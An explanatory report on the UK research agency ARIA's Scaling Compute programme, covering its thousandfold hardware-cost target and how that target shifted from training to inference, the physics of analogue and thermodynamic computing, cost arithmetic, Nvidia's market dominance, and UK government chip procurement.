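# Debates over ARIA's Scaling Compute programme: feasibility, acceleration and differential development

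## What is ARIA's Scaling Compute programme, and what does "a thousandth of the cost" mean?

Scaling Compute is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk science and engineering. ARIA launched it in March 2024 to make AI hardware more than a thousand times cheaper. People disagree about whether hardware can get that much cheaper, whether a programme of roughly £100 million can shift a market led by Nvidia and the big cloud companies, and whether cheaper computing would hasten dangerous AI more than it helps anyone guard against it. The answers depend on what exactly is supposed to fall to a thousandth of its current cost, and ARIA has not always described that in the same way.

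The UK government formally established ARIA in January 2023 and committed £800 million to it, according to PublicTechnology's *Government R&D unit unveils £42m project to ‘redefine’ computing*. ARIA was modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. Its programme directors hold much of the power and serve fixed terms. Each chooses a field, sets a goal and selects the teams that will pursue it. The director of Scaling Compute is Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer who had worked at Intel and co-founded the cloud-software company Sync Computing. His term is nearing its end, and ARIA has been recruiting people to take over.

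Compute means the computing power used to build or run an AI system. The amount used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Much of it comes from accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI, of which Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Training is the computation that sets a model's internal parameters. In a 2024 interview on IEEE Spectrum's podcast *Fixing the Future*, Bramhavar compared it to adjusting a long chain of knobs, a little at a time, until the network gives the right answers. Each small adjustment takes a huge calculation, usually spread over many GPUs. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer or have it carry out a task.

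### The idea behind the programme

In *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, Bramhavar (2023) argued that chips had become both faster and cheaper for more than fifty years, but that this had ended because the traditional ways of improving them were no longer worthwhile. He also argued that natural systems process complex information far more efficiently than computers do, so much more efficient processing must be physically possible. Unlike digital chips, these systems mostly do not separate memory from calculation, they tolerate noise rather than needing clean ones and zeros, and they do not run on a clock.

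Addition is an example of what he had in mind. A digital chip adds two numbers by passing them through a set of logic gates. But if two currents flow into one wire, the current in that wire is their sum, by Kirchhoff's law, without any logic gates. A grid of resistors uses the same principle for matrix multiplication, the operation all current AI accelerators rely on. Voltages represent one set of numbers, the resistors represent the other, and the currents that come out are the sums of their products. This is analogue in-memory computing, which does arithmetic with physical quantities in the place where the data are stored.

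Bramhavar cited projections of more than thousandfold efficiency gains for hardware of this sort, with the caveat that it computes at limited precision. He also pointed out that moving data to and from memory takes time and energy, so a better multiplier would not be enough by itself. In ARIA's *March update* in 2026, he acknowledged the limits of the argument from nature, saying that highly efficient intelligence is possible but "we just don't know how to build it".

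### Twelve projects and a growing budget

ARIA set a goal and let researchers propose ways of reaching it, rather than picking a technology in advance. ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) introduced the twelve chosen projects, grouped into three workstreams.

Two of the projects build simulators. Engineers can predict quite accurately how an ordinary digital chip will perform before anyone makes it, but the tools for more exotic hardware are much less mature. The research centre Imec and a group from Imperial College London, Edinburgh and Cambridge are writing software that estimates the speed, power use and cost of a complete system. Two more projects deal with networking, because moving data can limit a system as much as calculating does. Alphawave Semi, for instance, wants to connect tens of thousands of accelerators, up to 150 metres apart, at low cost and low power.

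The remaining eight projects, from seven organisations, try new ways of computing. Normal Computing, a start-up, uses networks of coupled oscillators to invert matrices, an operation that some alternative training methods need. It aims to do this with about a thousandth of the energy a GPU would use. By August 2025 it had a working chip, CN101, which Bramhavar called an exceptionally rare outcome for such ambitious work. However, Normal designed CN101 for inference, and ARIA concedes it is unclear how far the approach can scale.

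Fractile, another start-up, develops analogue in-memory arrays for matrix multiplication. It too plans to use them in inference hardware, and ARIA's *Scaling Compute* page lists as an open question whether they can be precise enough for large-scale training. Peter McMahon's group at Cornell University is working on the same problem by looking for training methods that succeed on low-precision hardware. Some of the risk is commercial. Rain AI, which leads two of the eight projects, had a $150 million funding round collapse, according to AIM Research's *Rain AI’s Neuromorphic Vision Hits Financial Hurdles*.

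ARIA favoured technologies that existing factories could mass-produce using CMOS, the standard chipmaking process. It passed over proposals on new memory materials and optical computing that it described as promising.

The launch budget was £42 million. ARIA offered up to £26 million for teams building hardware blocks to set specifications, £8 million for more radical ideas, £5 million for simulation software and an indicative £3 million for outside evaluation. By October 2024 the budget was "nearly £50 million", according to ARIA's *Introducing our R&D Creators + a deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024). ARIA then committed another £50 million to the Scaling Inference Lab, a testbed where companies can try new hardware inside complete working systems. CommonAI (2026), the organisation that runs the Lab, announced a first grant of £16 million in February 2026. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* page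 now puts the whole programme at nearly £100 million, so roughly half of ARIA's own spending goes to a laboratory for inference, although the programme began with training. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* has since promised the Lab at least £20 million more, which on the published figures is additional to ARIA's spending.

### What has to become a thousand times cheaper

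In the 2023 thesis, Bramhavar drew the technical target as a region on a graph of chip efficiency, in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), against memory density, in terabytes per square centimetre. He placed current products at 1 to 10 TOPS/W and 0.01 terabytes per square centimetre. Both quantities affect cost, but neither is a price. Bramhavar acknowledged this in a closing list of open questions, asking whether his cost estimates were accurate at industrial scale and whether the targets were far enough ahead of where industry would be in three to five years.

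By the time the programme launched, its target was defined in terms of cost. ARIA's *Scaling compute* (2024), the call for proposals, committed the agency to demonstrating that the hardware costs of training large AI models could fall by a factor of more than 1,000, and that this need not depend mainly on the most advanced chip factories. ARIA had changed the target after public feedback and workshops. Bramhavar had learned that the vast majority of AI hardware research already concerned inference, while training, which determines what models can do, was underserved. He had also come to think that economics matters as much as technical capability in whether a technology leaves the laboratory.

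ARIA tied the new target to three training tasks from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that records how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. Because the benchmark measures time, a very cheap system that took years would not obviously qualify. In ARIA's worked example, 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs completed a GPT training task in 58.3 minutes, at a combined capital and operating cost of £4.4 million. That is about £8,600 per GPU, far more than an hour of GPU time could cost, so the figure must be mostly the cost of the machine, not of the single run. Read literally, the target would be a £4,400 machine that does the same job in the same time.

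ARIA noted that the £4.4 million left out switches, optical cables, cooling and other capital items, and so understated the real cost. Such omissions can distort comparisons. A new system looks too expensive if its costing includes cables and cooling but the baseline (the existing commercial hardware used to measure the reduction) leaves them out. If both leave them out, a cheap chip that needs expensive supporting equipment looks better than it is. The meaningful measure is system-level cost, which covers a whole working installation, including memory, networking, power, cooling and software.

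ARIA also said that it did not expect to fund purely algorithmic improvements whose main benefits would be available on commercial hardware. These savings make the baseline cheaper, which puts the programme further from its goal.

That happened within a year. OpenAI released models that reason step by step before they answer, so they improve with more inference. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published more efficient ways to train large models. In *Moving Targets in AI*, Bramhavar (2025) admitted that he had not predicted how many forms valuable training would take. He now counted the initial training run, later fine-tuning and repeated inference, each with its own demands on hardware. He asked the funded teams whether ARIA should replace the cost target with a hardware specification such as operations per watt.

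The teams overwhelmingly wanted to keep cost as the measure. They reasoned that hardware specifications leave out too much, and that cost is the best single predictor of whether anyone will adopt a technology, as long as all costs are counted. By this measure, a chip with a record number of operations per watt does not meet the target if the memory and networking around it cost as much as before.

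It also obliges ARIA to keep measuring the competition, and the agency decided to pay for continuous benchmarking of commercial hardware until the programme ends in autumn 2027. Any claimed cost reduction depends heavily on the date of the baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that commercial hardware becomes five times cheaper for a given task between 2024 and 2027. A new system at a thousandth of the 2024 cost would then be only 200 times cheaper than the commercial alternative. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* funding page refers to "constant recalibration" of the targets, which implies the stricter test of comparing new systems with current hardware.

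The June 2024 tender, ARIA's *Scaling compute* (2024), sought an outside team that would also estimate the costs of the funded technologies and, after three years, compare them with commercial hardware. The February 2025 tender, ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2025), covers only commercial hardware. The funded teams still estimate their own manufacturing and energy costs and justify them to ARIA. Unless ARIA has arranged an independent check elsewhere, a thousandfold saving announced in 2027 could come from comparing an inventor's own cost estimate with an independent estimate for existing hardware.

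ARIA's wording changed most recently in September 2026, when *Scaling Compute* (2026) described the target set in 2024 as a reduction of more than 1,000 times in the cost of "running" large-scale AI. In 2024 ARIA had written "train". The agency did not present this as a change. Its funding page still referred to training a month earlier, and the programme's main page mentions only "the cost of AI hardware".

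The probable explanation is that AI spending had shifted towards inference. Inference is now the dominant cost of deployed AI, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026), and CommonAI justifies the Lab on the same grounds. ARIA also mentions that models have become more agentic, meaning they carry out tasks over many steps, often using other software as tools. The benchmarking has also moved towards inference. The 2025 tender covered initial training, fine-tuning and inference, but TEAS, the benchmark that came out of ARIA's funding, measures agentic inference, as EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) explains. The benchmark's developers at Edinburgh and Imperial found that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest, so even for inference a cost ratio means little without a stated speed.

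A cost target for "running" models is easier to meet than one for "training" them, at least for some of the hardware ARIA has funded. Noise and low precision do less harm when a model is only producing answers, and both Normal Computing and Fractile are targeting inference first. A thousandfold cut in the cost of inference would be an extraordinary result, but not the one ARIA set out to demonstrate in March 2024. In ARIA's defence, the distinction between training and inference has blurred, since developers now use repeated inference to make models more capable. But the shift to inference also takes the programme into an area that Bramhavar initially avoided because so many others were already working there.

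### The programme's own standard of success

In 2024, Bramhavar told Dina Genkina of IEEE Spectrum that the programme's four-year aim was to show "a viable path" to the thousandfold reduction. ARIA never promised a finished machine, and Bramhavar hoped that others would then take up the work, with large effects over about a decade. He did not expect a single breakthrough to be enough, because new chips, ways of connecting them and new algorithms would all have to work together without cancelling out one another's gains.

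The milestones in the call for proposals match that answer. Teams building hardware blocks have to demonstrate prototypes by the end of the programme's second phase. A block for matrix inversion must come within 1% of the correct result, using a tenth of the time and a thousandth of the energy of the best known alternative. In the third phase, the teams have to show that factories could make the devices at scale and analyse how a full system built from them could reach the cost target. The thousandfold figure for a whole system would therefore be calculated, so the simulators matter more than their small share of the budget suggests.

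ARIA says openly that many of its programmes will miss their targets, but people may find it hard to agree on whether this one has. Engineers can test whether a prototype meets its specification, but "viable" is a judgement about manufacturing volumes, software and prices that nobody will have observed by 2027. The Lab's test systems, which run real models and allow comparison with commercial equipment, are the nearest thing the programme has to a direct measurement, and they measure only inference.

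## Could AI hardware become a thousand times cheaper?

The laws of physics allow some of the calculations in AI systems to use a thousand times less energy. Making a whole system a thousand times cheaper is much harder, because those calculations account for only part of its cost and because commercial hardware keeps improving in the meantime.

### Arithmetic with currents, light and heat

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying a matrix of the model's parameters by a vector of data. In a resistor grid, the vector's numbers are voltages on horizontal wires. Resistors connect these wires to vertical ones, and their conductances (how easily they let current through) are the matrix's numbers. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor equals the voltage times the conductance, so each resistor performs one multiplication. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents add up in each vertical wire,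 and each total is one number in the answer.

Suppose two horizontal wires carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and feed the same vertical wire through conductances of 2 and 4 millisiemens. The two currents are 0.2 and 0.8 milliamps, and the vertical wire carries their sum, 1 milliamp, which is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 4. A grid with 1,000 wires in each direction does a million such multiplications at once.

The thousandfold projections in Bramhavar's thesis come from two papers. One is a 2019 blueprint by Cosemans and colleagues for analogue in-memory chips, with a goal of 10,000 TOPS/W. The other, *Optical Transformers* by Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), is about computing with light instead of electric currents. The researchers ran sample calculations from a small language model on a laboratory device that shines a display through a screen of adjustable pixels. The device could not run the whole model,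 so they measured its errors and simulated the rest. The simulated model worked nearly as well as a digital one.

They then estimated that a full-scale machine would use about 140 times less energy than Nvidia's A100, then the leading GPU, for a model with 530 billion parameters, and about 8,500 times less for a hypothetical model with four quadrillion. The advantage grows with size because light can copy a number to many places without using extra energy, so a larger model spreads the energy needed to load each number over more multiplications. A thousandfold gain would take a model with more than ten trillion parameters and about 3,000 optical units, each holding ten million parameters.

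Both projections are for inference at limited precision, and neither estimates cost. ARIA passed over optical computing, although Peter McMahon, who co-wrote the optical paper, leads the programme's Cornell project.

Normal Computing's method for inverting matrices uses heat. Thermal noise makes a weight on a spring jiggle slightly, and the variance of its position is proportional to one divided by the spring's stiffness, so measuring the jiggling gives the inverse of the stiffness. *Thermodynamic Linear Algebra* (Aifer, Donatella and colleagues, 2023) extends this to many coupled oscillators, whose stiffnesses and couplings form a matrix A. Once the system reaches equilibrium, the extent to which each pair of oscillators moves together gives one entry of the inverse of A. *Digitally Optimized Initializations for Fast Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) describes the working version, which replaces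 the springs with electrical circuits and injects noise into them.

The time this takes grows with the square of the matrix's size, while the usual digital method's time grows with the cube. That would be a big advantage for large matrices. The advantage is smaller against the best digital algorithms known in theory, whose time grows with a power of about 2.3. Cutting the thermodynamic method's error to a tenth also makes it take a hundred times as long.

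### What the projections leave out

In simulations that left out the analogue imprecision of thermodynamic hardware, Aifer and colleagues found that their method could beat a GPU at inverting large matrices. In every case they examined, most of the running time was spent on a digital step, translating the matrix into settings for the circuit. Their physical device had inverted only 8-by-8 matrices. The time the system takes to settle also varies widely between matrices. In *Increasing the clock speed of a thermodynamic computer by adding noise* (2024), two 4-by-4 examples differ about a thousandfold, and the slower one would need about a second. To shorten this time, the paper proposes scaling up the matrix and adding noise to match.

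Resistor grids have a similar problem at their edges. The rest of the computer is digital, so converters have to turn numbers into voltages on the way in and currents into numbers on the way out. Larger grids help, since doubling the wires in each direction quadruples the multiplications but only doubles the conversions. However, the grids also have to hold the matrices, and if the whole model does not fit, the machine must load it piece by piece and loses much of the saving.

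Moving data uses far more energy than arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives illustrative figures of 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and 5,000 femtojoules for reading a single bit from DRAM, the usual form of main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about 500 times as much energy as the operation itself. Digital chips reduce the number of fetches by reusing each number many times. The best argument for computing inside the memory is that it goes further and avoids moving much of the data at all. But even in the optical design, Anderson and colleagues found that loading and reading data used most of the energy. They thought existing components were efficient enough, but called a machine that is fast, large and efficient at once "still an open challenge".

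Noise sets another limit. Photons arrive at random, so the ratio of signal to noise grows only with the square root of their number. Each extra bit of precision requires doubling that ratio, which takes four times as much light.

Training is harder on such hardware than inference. It changes each parameter by tiny amounts over many steps, and a change smaller than the noise can be lost. It also rewrites the parameters constantly, whereas the optical estimate assumes that the machine loads them once and reuses them forever. Ho and colleagues note that training can work with 8-bit and perhaps even 4-bit numbers, which is encouraging for imprecise hardware, though digital systems that train this way usually keep a more precise copy of the parameters for the small updates. An analogue system could do the same, but it would need digital memory and would have to keep moving data between that memory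 and the analogue hardware.

### A cheap part in an expensive system

Suppose a new technology affects a share f of a system's cost and makes that share s times cheaper. If the old system cost 1, the new one costs:

(1 − f) + f/s

If 90% of a system's cost (f = 0.9) falls by a factor of 1,000 (s = 1,000), the new cost is 0.1 + 0.0009, or 0.1009 of the original. The whole system is then only 9.9 times cheaper. Even if that 90% became free, the gain would be only tenfold. A thousandfold gain requires the untouched share to be below 0.1% of the original cost.

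The research institute Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, made up 13%, so making them a thousand times cheaper would reduce the total by only about 13%. An analogue in-memory chip could save more because it could also replace some of the memory. But even if logic, memory and advanced packaging all became a thousand times cheaper, the whole chip would become only about ten times cheaper, because the remaining parts, such as the substrate and power delivery, make up about a tenth of the cost. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the chip's components, so networking, cooling and buildings would add to these costs.

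The formula implies that ARIA's teams cannot cut the cost of AI hardware a thousandfold by replacing one component and leaving the rest unchanged. It does not rule out a reduction that large, because a sufficiently different machine might not need today's memory, packaging or networking.

ARIA's target does not cover salaries. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the largest expenses in developing models such as GPT-4. If hardware became a thousand times cheaper, the cost of developing such a model would therefore fall by less than a factor of a thousand.

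By the same formula, a thousandfold cut in energy use would lower the total cost of a large AI data centre by only about 7%. In Epoch AI's model, a large American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of the hardware spread over its lifetime. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment running at 71% of capacity and 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads. Electricity's share of the total stays between about 5% and 8% for hardware lifetimes of three to seven years. A more efficient processor alone would save less, because GPUs draw only about 40% of an AI data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

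Lower energy use can still be worth more than the saving on the electricity bill. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) agrees that energy is cheap compared with hardware, but reports that companies struggle to get grid connections. If a company can get only 100 megawatts, efficient chips let it do more with them. Heat also limits how much work a chip can do at once. Marc Bright, who leads Normal Computing's silicon team, argues in ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) that working with noise reduces power density and so avoids those limits. If the same silicon could then do more work, the hardware cost of each operation would fall too, though energy measurements can't show by how much.

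ARIA has sometimes been too quick to infer lower costs from higher efficiency. In 2025, Bramhavar showed a chart of commercial accelerators with a marked target that, according to the caption, would make AI hardware a thousand times cheaper if reached. The data came from *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) Update* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2023), which compiles peak performance and peak power. Turning a position on that chart into a cost reduction requires further assumptions about prices, memory and everything else around the chip, so the funded teams were right to prefer a cost target.

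### Commercial hardware is improving too

Conventional AI hardware is quickly getting cheaper for the same performance. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, performance per dollar would grow 4.9-fold in four years, so a machine a thousand times cheaper than 2024 hardware would be about 200 times cheaper than its competitors in 2028. Epoch's uncertainty range of 36% to 66% a year puts that figure between about 130 and 290. Growth was uneven, with performance per dollar barely changing until mid-2024, then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, the chip in ARIA's worked example, had offered in early 2024.

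These figures use peak performance and the price of the chip alone, so they are only a rough guide to system-level cost. Memory and communication between chips can matter as much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index, published in November 2026, that takes both into account for inference.

Bramhavar hoped for large effects over about a decade. If the value for money of commercial chips improved by 49% a year, it would be about 54 times higher in 2034 than in 2024. A new machine that met the original thousandfold target in 2034 would then be about 19 times better value than commercial chips, which would still be a large commercial advantage. But at the same rate, commercial chips would reach the thousandfold mark around 2041 anyway, so ARIA would have brought it forward by about seven years.

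Ordinary chips may not be able to keep this up. Ho and colleagues estimated the greatest energy efficiency that conventional digital chips could reach. They added the energy lost through leakage to the minimum energy needed to switch transistors and charge wires. Their central estimate was about 200 times the efficiency of processors in 2023, but it is very uncertain. For transistor switching alone, the highest and lowest estimates differ more than three thousandfold. They assumed 4-bit arithmetic and left out reversible logic, an unconventional design that recovers some of the energy.

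Epoch AI estimates that energy efficiency is improving by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, the remaining 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years, until the late 2030s. This limit supports ARIA's case in one way, because a thousandfold energy gain over 2023 would probably need something other than conventional digital chips. But any new technology must compete for more than a decade with conventional chips that are still improving substantially. Prices could keep falling after efficiency stops improving, if manufacturers find cheaper ways to make the same chips.

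### When smaller gains multiply

A thousandfold reduction could come from three separate tenfold gains, if they multiplied. The cost of a training run is the number of operations times the cost of each one, so an algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations, run on a chip that does each for a tenth of the cost, would make training a hundred times cheaper. Shorter number formats can reduce the cost further, because they use less memory and network traffic and need simpler circuits.

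Cost reductions in separate components of a system do not multiply. Suppose chips are 60% of a system's cost and networking is 40%. If each becomes ten times cheaper, the system costs 6% plus 4%, or 10%, of what it did before, which is a tenfold reduction rather than a hundredfold one. Both improvements are needed to achieve this, since making only the chips ten times cheaper would roughly halve the system's cost.

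Gains can also overlap when techniques exploit the same property of neural networks. Low-precision digital formats and analogue hardware both rely on neural networks' tolerance of small errors, so a network already reduced to 4-bit numbers may have little tolerance left for analogue noise. This is a difficulty for the King's College London project, which combines in-memory computing with stochastic computing and learning methods that respond to events instead of running continuously. ARIA describes the advantages as multiplicative. They may be, but the team will have to test the full combination to show it, because separate tests would not reveal whether the techniques interfere with each other.

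Some gains help GPUs as much as they help the new hardware. A new algorithm that made training ten times cheaper on both, for example, would bring the 2024 target closer but leave the new hardware's advantage over GPUs unchanged. Bramhavar wants the programme's hardware either to compound with advances in algorithms or to inspire new branches of algorithms. The second outcome is more valuable to the programme if the new algorithms run well only on the new hardware.

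The projected energy advantage of optical hardware depends heavily on the GPU it is compared with. Anderson and colleagues raised their largest projected advantage from about 8,500-fold to more than 100,000-fold by assuming lower-energy memory access, better converters and 4-bit numbers. However, they compared this future optical machine with an existing GPU, which used about 300 femtojoules for each multiplication and addition. They also considered a hypothetical next-generation GPU that would use about 10 femtojoules. Against that GPU, the 140-fold advantage for the 530-billion-parameter model would shrink to about fivefold, unless the optical machine also improved.

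### What the funded teams have shown so far

Normal Computing's working chip, CN101, is the most tangible result, but the thousandfold energy saving is still a goal on the company's roadmap. ARIA's March 2026 account gives no measured energy use, speed or system-level cost for the chip. *Silicon meets serendipity*, a trade-press article by Harold, calls scaling the approach to large models a long-term challenge.

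ARIA's programme page describes the other teams' aims but gives no system-level costs. Fractile wants to run leading models orders of magnitude faster than current hardware. Signaloid is trying to speed up approximate matrix inversion with digital circuits based on ideas from thermodynamic computing, which would avoid some of the problems caused by analogue noise. Cornell's training methods, if they work, could make several of the other projects more useful, but they would probably benefit low-precision digital chips too. KU Leuven is designing processors for combinatorial optimisation, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. This is a valuable problem, but language models spend most of their computing on other operations. One of Rain AI's two projects aims only to show in simulations that analogue hardware could train networks of modern size.

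ARIA's benchmarking of commercial hardware began in May 2025, and Bramhavar promised quarterly reports. Some of the funded devices may not be ready to compare with that hardware before the programme ends in autumn 2027. Normal Computing plans to follow CN101 with a second chip in 2026 and a third, for advanced video models, in late 2027 or early 2028.

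## Can a programme of about £100 million change a market led by Nvidia and the big cloud companies?

Scaling Compute is far too small to change the market through its own spending, and ARIA never expected it to. The programme aims to produce results that persuade companies, investors and governments to spend much more. Since 2024 a lot of money has gone into new AI chips, including those of one company that ARIA funded early, but there is little evidence that ARIA caused this.

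### The difference in scale

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is about $53 million an hour. Scaling Compute's budget of nearly £100 million is about $130 million, so Nvidia takes in that much every two and a half hours.

Nvidia's biggest customers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, known as hyperscalers because they run the largest cloud data centres. Together with Meta, they expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The programme's budget of about £100 million, which has to last several years, equals about an hour and a half of that spending.

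These comparisons are a little unfair, because ARIA pays for prototypes and tests, which cost much less than data centres. But the programme is small even by the standards of start-ups. OLIX, a London chip company founded in 2024, raised $220 million in one funding round in early 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026).

The size of the market also helps ARIA's case. If a new technology cut the four companies' capital spending by 1%, they would save about $7.3 billion a year, or 56 times ARIA's budget. A one-in-56 chance of saving that much for just one year would be worth the programme's cost. This calculation leaves out the much larger sums that others would have to spend to bring the technology to market, and most of the savings would go to American companies, not to the British taxpayers who paid for the research. Still,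 a small budget is not enough reason to dismiss the programme.

### Why buyers stay with Nvidia

Software is one obstacle for a rival chip that a comparison of budgets does not capture. Programmers have spent nearly two decades writing and tuning code for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running calculations on its GPUs. Many AI researchers now use higher-level tools such as PyTorch, which can run on other hardware, but engineers still have to write fast versions of many operations for each new chip and fix whatever breaks. Analogue chips add to the work, because a model may need adjusting to tolerate their errors.

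Nvidia also sells whole racks in which its processors, networking and software are designed to work together, so a start-up with a better network switch cannot simply plug it into one. ARIA believes a key bottleneck is the lack of an open platform where small companies could demonstrate their technology.

The chips also have to be manufactured. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published by the science and technology ministry, DSIT, acknowledges that small companies struggle to get access to the most advanced chip factories. Facilities for pilot production, the stage between a laboratory prototype and a product, are also scarce in the UK. ARIA's preference for standard manufacturing processes should reduce this problem, but the teams will still need a factory willing to take their orders.

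Buyers have good reasons to be cautious too. If a cloud company fills a data centre with a start-up's chips, and the chips fail or the start-up goes bankrupt, an expensive building may stand idle. DSIT warns that many British companies will struggle to get beyond prototypes without credible early customers. But those customers want to see the technology in a working system, and a start-up may not be able to afford to build one until it has customers.

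Nvidia could also cut its prices. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the latest quarter, so the direct cost of what it sold was about a quarter of its revenue. It could cut prices almost fourfold before they fell below that cost, although it would then have nothing left for research and other expenses. A rival whose hardware was three times cheaper could lose its whole advantage, while one that was a hundred times cheaper would still be about 25 times cheaper after such a cut. A credible rival might therefore make AI hardware cheaper for buyers even if it sold few chips itself.

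Graphcore, a chip company from Bristol, is the obvious British precedent. It designed an AI processor with an unusually large amount of on-chip memory, to reduce the time and energy spent moving data. It raised about $700 million, more than five times the budget of Scaling Compute, and investors valued it at about $2.8 billion at the end of 2020. But in 2022 it lost about $205 million on revenue of only $2.7 million, and in July 2024 the Japanese group SoftBank bought it, reportedly for less than investors had put in. Even with this funding and a working product, Graphcore did not win enough customers. It never offered anything like a thousandfold saving, though, so its failure is compatible with ARIA's view that buyers need a much bigger reason to switch.

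### ARIA's case for a small programme

Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 12 November 2024 that Bramhavar had chosen the thousandfold target after talking to hyperscalers and AI companies (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). He said a gain that large would be enough to make the industry reconsider its assumptions about supply chains and investment. He added that it was unlikely to happen without ARIA's programme, because it was so far beyond what companies were already doing.

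Baroness Brown, who chaired the committee, asked whether ARIA would keep funding a project that looked likely to reach only a hundredfold improvement. Gur replied that ARIA would revisit why it had chosen the target. If it still believed that only a thousandfold gain would change what companies thought worth investing in, it would probably stop the project or steer it towards a new approach, and Bramhavar would decide.

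Clifford then said that ARIA would recognise clear dead ends, but would probably not find out while it was still funding a project whether an improvement was tenfold, a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Success would require a lot of capital that ARIA does not have, he said, so the question was whether other funders would take over. This makes Gur's rule difficult to apply, because Bramhavar may have to decide whether a project can reach 1,000x before anyone can measure it.

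It would also be strange to abandon hardware for being only a hundred times cheaper, since buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a much smaller gain in performance per dollar. The thousandfold target makes more sense for choosing ambitious projects at the start than for deciding whether to keep them.

Gur explained the wider theory in an interview with Gilliam, in *Inside ARIA, the UK's Bet to Build Scientific Revolutions*. He compared venture capitalists to surfers looking for a wave that has already begun to form. ARIA's job, he said, is to find flat water and put in the energy to start a wave that investors will then want to ride. He hoped for a new industry or technology platform, and said a single successful product would often count as a loss for ARIA.

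In the Lords, Baroness Neville-Jones raised a difficulty with copying DARPA. The American agency is part of a defence department with a huge budget, which can buy what DARPA develops, but ARIA has no such customer. Gur agreed that this was a big difference. He said ARPA-E, the American energy research agency where he had worked, had to rely on entrepreneurs and the private sector. Clifford thought the British government was too small a customer to be "the core" of ARIA's programmes, and said companies should look to global markets.

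If Gur's theory explains what happens in AI hardware, investors should have been mostly absent before ARIA arrived, and ARIA's results should have helped to bring them in. The first condition is only partly met, because companies such as Graphcore had been raising money for AI chips for years, and ARIA has since moved from training towards inference, the busier field.

### How the Scaling Inference Lab works

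The Lab is ARIA's most direct response to closed systems and cautious buyers. ARIA said in September 2026 that the Lab plans to build a new experimental rack every six months. Each rack contains one unproven technology, such as a new accelerator, memory or network, in an otherwise working system, and users then run real AI models on it.

ARIA calls each of these experiments a cluster. The first, with the company Quettaflop AI, uses pipeline parallelism, which divides a model's layers among several machines. Each machine runs its layers and passes the result to the next. No single machine has to hold the whole model, so cheap or older GPUs may be useful.

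The second cluster, with Callosum, combines different kinds of accelerators and uses software to give each the work it does best. The third, with Oriole Networks, tests optical circuit switching, which sets up direct paths for light between parts of the system instead of having electronic switches read and forward the data. The aim is to change those paths within nanoseconds.

None of these experiments needs a new kind of processor, which may be why the Lab could start with them. The first experiment may produce savings soonest, but those savings would also apply to the GPUs that ARIA's new chips have to beat.

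ARIA pays for system integration and testing, and the partners must match this with money or technical work. This differs from the original grants. Gur told the Lords that ARIA covered the full cost of research and did not ask for match funding, because a match would suggest that another institution already saw the work as a priority. By that reasoning, the Lab's partners are more likely than the original teams to have gone ahead without ARIA. But a company that contributes its own resources also has more reason to use what it learns from the testbed.

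A good result from the Lab would give a buyer much better evidence than a demonstration of a chip on a laboratory bench. It would not show whether a factory could make the technology in large numbers, or whether its supplier would still exist in five years.

### The government becomes a customer

In June 2026 the government took on a much bigger role as a buyer than Clifford had described. In its plan, DSIT promised over £1.1 billion of public and private investment in AI hardware. The largest part is a £750 million supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, the UK's public computing facilities for AI research. DSIT set aside £400 million of this for specialised chips, including £150 million for an advance market commitment, in which the government agrees to buy novel inference chips early to help their makers bring them to market.

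DSIT planned to award the first contracts in the summer. The government announced them, worth £146.8 million in total, on 6 December (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million*, 2026). They went to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. These contracts alone are worth about 50% more than ARIA's programme.

Fractile has the strongest connection to ARIA because it is one of the original grant holders. Lumai, an Oxford optical computing company that ARIA originally passed over, is the technology partner in the Lab's fourth cluster, though in September 2026 ARIA was still describing only the first three clusters. DSIT had already featured Lumai in its June plan, so the Lab is unlikely to have brought the company to the government's attention. OLIX is not among the seven organisations with ARIA grants for new ways of computing, nor is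 it a partner in any of the four clusters.

The purchases show that the government wants a British AI chip industry. They are much weaker evidence that anyone would choose these chips over Nvidia's in an open market, because the government reserved the money for novel hardware. Ministers also wanted to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and create jobs, of which they expect 450. The state is a customer of Fractile and OLIX and has also invested in them through its Sovereign AI fund.

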